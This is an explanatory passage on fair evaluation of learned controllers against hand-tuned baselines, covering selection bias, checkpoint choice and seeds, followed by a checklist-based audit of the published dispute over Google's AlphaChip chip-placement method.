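A hand-designed controller doesn't deteriorate during training, but its settings usually come from a search, so selection inflates its best score as it does the best checkpoint's. If an engineer tries 400 equally good gain settings for a quadrotor controller and each score has an independent standard error of 3, the best will look 8.9 points better than it is, on average. An experimenter who tests the network on new episodes but reports the hand-designed controller's winning score from the search would therefore favour the hand-designed one.

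The excess is probably smaller in practice, because similar gains produce similar flights and tend to be lucky or unlucky together when the test conditions are the same. Running the chosen gains once on the test episodes removes the excess, so the engineer does not need to estimate it. Mateos-Bravo and colleagues followed this principle by choosing the best of nine fixed settings on separate tuning seeds. Heuristics written by coding agents need the same treatment, because the agent keeps the best of many programs.

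Neither side should use the test episodes to choose anything. Researchers may select a network's training settings, its checkpoint and sometimes its training run. Scoring the final network on one untouched test set keeps all of these choices from inflating the result.

Reporting only the best of several training runs changes what the score measures. To measure what one run usually achieves, the experimenter should use the selection rule to pick one checkpoint from each run, test it, and average the scores across runs. A firm that plans to train ten networks and use the best one can report that network's test score instead, but it should count all ten runs in the tuning budget.

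### What to publish

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the choice and to see how much it affected the result. For the shop, an experimenter could publish this:

| Item | Learned controller | (s,S) rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Highest average validation profit within each training run | Highest average validation profit within each search |
| Candidates | Starting policy and 20 checkpoints, one every 250,000 days of training | All pairs of s and S that the search tried |
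| Validation episodes | 100, the same for every candidate | The same 100 |
| Test score | Chosen policy from each run, on 500 new episodes | Chosen pair from each search, on the same 500 |
| Final-policy score | Last policy from each run, on the same 500 | Not applicable |
| Saved controller | Weights of the chosen and last policies | The values of s and S |

Comparing the scores of the selected and final policies shows how much the result depends on checkpoint selection. If the selected policies average a profit of 320 and the final policies 315, the selection rule hardly matters. If the final policies average 200, a firm that retrains every month would also need to run validation every month to get the higher profit, and the comparison should include the cost of that validation.

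The weights matter because a reader cannot recreate a checkpoint from its score. A reader can reproduce an (s,S) rule from its two numbers, but repeating a training run may produce a different network that peaks at a different step. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* saved no checkpoints from the mathematics runs on two of its three main models, and the published scores come from validation logs, so nobody can now run those policies on new problems.

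## Auditing a published claim: the dispute over chip placement

The steps for running a fair comparison also work as a checklist for judging someone else's. A reader can take them in this order:

1. Claim: which methods did the researchers compare, on which tasks and by what score?
2. Information: what did each method receive, and did any of it come from another method?
3. Tuning: who set up the baselines, and did they use them as intended?
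4. Compute: how much calculation did each side use, including earlier training?
5. Seeds: how many independent runs are behind each number?
6. Checkpoint: which result did the researchers report, and how did they choose it?
7. Wording: does the conclusion go further than the results?

Google's reinforcement-learning method for laying out computer chips, which Google now calls AlphaChip, is a demanding test of this list because specialists have argued over almost every item since 2021.

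### Placing the large components of a chip

Designers divide a chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block may contain a few hundred large components called macros, many of them memory, and hundreds of thousands of tiny logic circuits called standard cells. The macros must fit on a fixed rectangle without overlapping and leave room for the cells and wires. Badly placed macros make the wires longer, which can waste power and slow the chip.

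Routing every wire takes too long to repeat for each trial layout, so AlphaChip learns from a quick estimate called the proxy cost:

proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion.

The wirelength term adds up half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around each group of connected points. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so half its perimeter is 3 + 4 = 7. Density measures how full the most crowded parts of the layout are, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring would be. The weights γ and λ set how much density and congestion count.

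*Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the policy places the macros one at a time on a grid. A simple program then positions groups of standard cells as if springs connected them, and the policy receives a reward based on the result. After training, a commercial tool places the individual cells and routes the wires. Engineers can then measure the finished layout's wire length, power and timing.

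Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method in the journal *Nature* in 2021, as *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*. They pre-trained the network on 20 blocks, then trained it further on each of five test blocks from the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. They compared it with three baselines:

- Human designers.
- Simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.
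- RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components out as if they were electric charges.

They reported that their method got better results than both programs and, in under six hours, produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

### Two rounds of replication

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the code Google released and rebuilt the missing parts. They used three public processor designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined their results with an unpublished internal Google study and concluded that AlphaChip does worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software.

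Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng and colleagues had not run the published method. The replication omitted pre-training, used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, ran on 8 GPUs instead of 16, and stopped training too early. It also used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres.

Cheng and colleagues then ran a second study, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. It includes 7-nanometre designs and the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024. The table shows some of its wire-length results, where 1.00 is the length with pre-trained AlphaChip and lower is better.

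| Design | AlphaChip from scratch | AlphaChip pre-trained | Annealing | RePlAce | Commercial tool | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 7 nm (Google's version) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
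| MemPool, 12 nm | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

(The first row uses an estimate of wire length, and the others use the length after routing.)

Goldie and colleagues were right that leaving out pre-training had put AlphaChip at a disadvantage. Pre-training shortened the wires on all five designs, including by 22% on the 7-nanometre BlackParrot. But the commercial tool still had the shortest wires on every design, and annealing beat AlphaChip on four of the five. Most of these results fit Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that annealing and human designers remain superior. The exception is MemPool, where AlphaChip had slightly shorter wires and a lower proxy cost than annealing, although its total timing violations were larger.

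### Claim: which score decides

The ranking depends heavily on which score is used. On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, pre-trained AlphaChip has a much lower proxy cost than the human layout (0.908 against 1.186), but the human layout's wires are 27% shorter. AlphaChip and annealing both minimise the proxy cost, while the human designers and the commercial tool do not, so only the finished layouts give a fair comparison of all four.

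Cheng and colleagues used 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design to check how well the proxy cost predicts the finished result. The rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power, and below 0.1 for both timing measures.

Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this test, which found weaker correlations for wire length and power. They pointed out that it included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the study's own results. Restricting the range tends to weaken a correlation, but a designer usually has to choose among good layouts, where the proxy cost seems to give little help with timing.

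### Information: starting positions and earlier chips

Cheng and colleagues found that Google's code requires every component to have a position before AlphaChip starts. In their experiments, these positions came from commercial tools. The original article did not mention this input. An information contract would list starting positions for AlphaChip and annealing, but not for RePlAce or the human designers.

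To measure the effect, they placed all the components at a single point before running AlphaChip, and tried this with three different points. The wires were 7–10% shorter with the commercial tools' positions than in these three runs. However, in 18 ordinary runs on the same design, wire length had a standard deviation of 5.5% of the average. Chance alone would therefore give the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of about 7.7%.

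Goldie and colleagues reply that the policy never sees the starting positions. Google's code used these positions only to even out the sizes of the cell groups. Goldie's team argues that placing everything at one point produced useless groups. When they removed the positions and balanced the groups another way, the wire length on one TPU block fell from 5,176 to 5,133, less than 1%, while total timing violations grew by about 5%.

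In their second study, Cheng and colleagues no longer found a benefit from the positions. The wires were 5% shorter without them, but this again compares single runs, and the run with positions produced longer wires than eight of nine similar runs. The two sides now largely agree on this point, although neither has repeated the test enough to rule out a small effect.

Pre-training gives AlphaChip another kind of information, because the network has learned from 20 earlier blocks. This is legitimate as long as none of those blocks is also a test block. In his 2024 version of the critique, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov objects that outsiders cannot check this because Google hasn't released the pre-training data. Goldie and colleagues deny any overlap and say Markov has no evidence for it.

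### Tuning: how strong the baselines were

Markov argues that the original baselines were weak. Google gave RePlAce cells that were already grouped, although RePlAce's designers built it to place cells individually. The article did not describe how annealing started or how much effort the human designers made. Goldie and colleagues answer that, before publication, they corresponded extensively with Andrew Kahng, the senior author of RePlAce, to get its settings right.

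Cheng and colleagues gave annealing more kinds of moves and two ways of choosing a starting layout. On 17 public circuits from a 2004 benchmark, annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip every time and a shorter estimated wire length 16 times. RePlAce beat AlphaChip on both measures on all 17 circuits. AlphaChip had no pre-training in this first study.

AlphaChip may also have needed more tuning. Goldie and colleagues say that the weights on density and congestion should probably change for older technologies, where the limits on wiring space are different. Cheng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, as Google engineers had suggested. They also tried two other pairs of weights on two of the public circuits, and annealing had the lower proxy cost each time. This is some evidence that the weights do not explain the result, but the tests covered only two circuits and did not use a pre-trained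 network.

The commercial tools are harder to judge. Goldie and colleagues object to a comparison with closed software released years after their method. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested two older versions of the tool that predate the *Nature* article. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, both produced wires 12–13% shorter than the average for AlphaChip trained from scratch.

Google had run its own comparison in May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. If two methods were equally good, a score of 13 to 4 or better would occur only about 2.5% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing comparisons with these tools, and outsiders cannot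 repeat the test because the blocks are secret.

Both results could be correct. AlphaChip may do better on chips similar to those in its pre-training data, or Google's engineers may know better how to run it. The commercial tools may also have been configured better in one study than in the other.

### Compute: six hours of what?

The six hours cover the further training on a test block but not the 48 hours of pre-training. Markov calls this misleading because the baselines need no pre-training. The disagreement is about how to count the pre-training time, which would add 9.6 hours per block if Google used the pre-trained network only for the five test blocks, but about half an hour per block if Google used it for 100.

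The two sides also disagree about how much pre-training speeds up chip placement. Goldie and colleagues report that, on Ariane, a network trained from scratch needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one produced in six. In the second study by Cheng and colleagues, the two took similar amounts of time on three versions of Ariane. On a design four times as large, only the pre-trained network succeeded, so pre-training may matter more on bigger problems.

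That study used 256 programs to collect experience and doubled the length of training, but still used only eight GPUs. Cheng and colleagues consider this sufficient. They say more collectors would add little speed, and they quote a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommends an eight-GPU setup. That paper's experiment tried no more than eight GPUs, so it can't show what 16 would add.

Annealing used far less compute. On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip used 576 processor threads and eight GPUs for 58 hours, while annealing used 80 threads for just under ten hours. AlphaChip used about 43 times as much processor time, not counting the GPUs. More compute might still improve AlphaChip's layouts, but it would also widen the gap, and Markov argues that annealing should then get a larger budget too.

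### Seeds: a lucky run in the results table

Placement has no demand sequences or starting states to vary, so most of the luck comes from training and the choice of blocks. In the first study's main table, AlphaChip had the smallest total timing violation of six methods on the 45-nanometre Ariane, at 25.8 nanoseconds. But its average over 18 runs was 65.3, worse than the human layout (46.8) and a newer academic program, AutoDMP (37.5), so its first place came from a good run.

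The second study repeated training nine times and annealing ten times on the 7-nanometre Ariane:

| Average ± standard deviation | AlphaChip from scratch | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.949 ± 0.010 | 0.926 ± 0.010 |
| Wire length (mm) | 1,008 ± 15 | 898 ± 5 |
| Total timing violation (ns) | 160 ± 88 | 94 ± 33 |

With this many runs, annealing's lead in wire length is much too large to be luck, but its lead in timing is only about twice the standard error. The runs also don't measure how much a pre-trained network varies. Measuring that for the whole method would require repeating the pre-training as well.

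### Checkpoint: which layout counts

A layout is a finished product whose proxy cost can be calculated exactly. A researcher can therefore run many searches and keep the layout with the lowest cost without the inflated score that comes from choosing a policy by its results on noisy test episodes. Cheng and colleagues do this for annealing, running 320 parallel searches in the first study.

Failed runs are a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip could learn normally in one run and fail in another with the same seed on the same machine. They reran AlphaChip before declaring a failure. This is generous to AlphaChip when judging how good its layouts can be, but a firm would also need to know how often it fails.

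Later processing can make it unclear what produced the final layout. According to Markov, Google applied annealing to AlphaChip's layouts and did not report how much this step contributed. The commercial tool can also move macros after the policy has placed them. *See it to Place it* (2026), another placement study, fixes the macros before the final evaluation because letting them move changed their positions considerably.

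### Wording: superior, comparable and superhuman

The claim of "superior or comparable" area is modest because area hardly changes. Goldie and colleagues say that they treat area as a fixed constraint and do not optimise it, so comparable area is weak evidence for the method. Area can still vary a little. In the first replication, the standard-cell area of the 45-nanometre Ariane differed by about 5% between methods.

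Google DeepMind's later *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* uses stronger wording, describing "superhuman" layouts in three generations of TPU. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the third. They argue that Google would not risk a multibillion-dollar project to support a research paper.

This is good evidence that Google's engineers find AlphaChip useful, which bears on the system question, but it doesn't show what a well-tuned competing method would have achieved on the same blocks. According to *A2Perf* (2025), a benchmark that includes Google's code, designers use such programs for a first layout and then refine it by hand, so the quality of a finished chip also reflects the designers' work.

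Both sides have sometimes claimed more than their evidence supports. Markov's conclusion that AlphaChip lags behind its rivals relied partly on a replication without pre-training. Goldie and colleagues write that even this weakened version beat RePlAce. Its proxy cost was lower in all four cases where RePlAce produced a result, but RePlAce produced shorter wires in three of them.

### What the reviews decided

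*Nature* added an editor's note in September 2023 saying it was investigating the article's performance claims. A year later, it removed the note and published an addendum by the Google team. Goldie and colleagues regard this as vindication, while Markov argues that the addendum did not answer the main concerns. Markov's published critique is also under investigation, and as of 2026 it carries an expression of concern from its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, about the critique's content and the transparency of its disclosures.

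Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method, Kahng helped to create RePlAce, and Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Markov also repeats allegations of research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. A reader can judge the comparison without settling these allegations, because the same experiments are missing whether or not they are true.

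### Experiments that would settle each point

| Item | Type of disagreement | Experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What counts as better | Score every method's finished layouts on wire length, power and timing, with the importance of each fixed in advance |
| Information: starting positions | Facts, now mostly agreed | Run AlphaChip ten times with the positions and ten times without, on several blocks |
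| Information: earlier chips | Facts | Test the released network on blocks designed after August 2024 |
| Tuning | Facts about the results, and which baselines are fair | Let each method's own experts tune it on the same practice blocks, then test all methods on new ones |
| Compute | Mostly what counts as equal | Plot layout quality against total cost for each method, including AlphaChip with 16 GPUs and 512 collectors |
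| Seeds | Facts | Repeat both pre-training and further training, and report every run |
| Checkpoint | Facts | Publish layouts before and after annealing, with the number of failed runs |
| Wording | Whether use in real chips shows superiority | Give engineers unlabelled layouts from each method to refine, then compare the finished blocks and the hours spent |

Secrecy is the main obstacle to auditing the claims. Google has not released its TPU blocks, and Goldie and colleagues say that Cheng and colleagues did not supply the files needed to repeat the first study despite more than ten requests. The second study's code and data are public, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a replication of the original claims.

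Google could resolve part of the dispute without disclosing its chip designs, by running its best version of AlphaChip on the public designs. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that nobody can say the claims are wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Goldie and colleagues point to their results on Ariane and on a 2015 contest benchmark. Markov objects that the contest designs have only a few macros each, so results on them are weak evidence about performance on blocks with hundreds.
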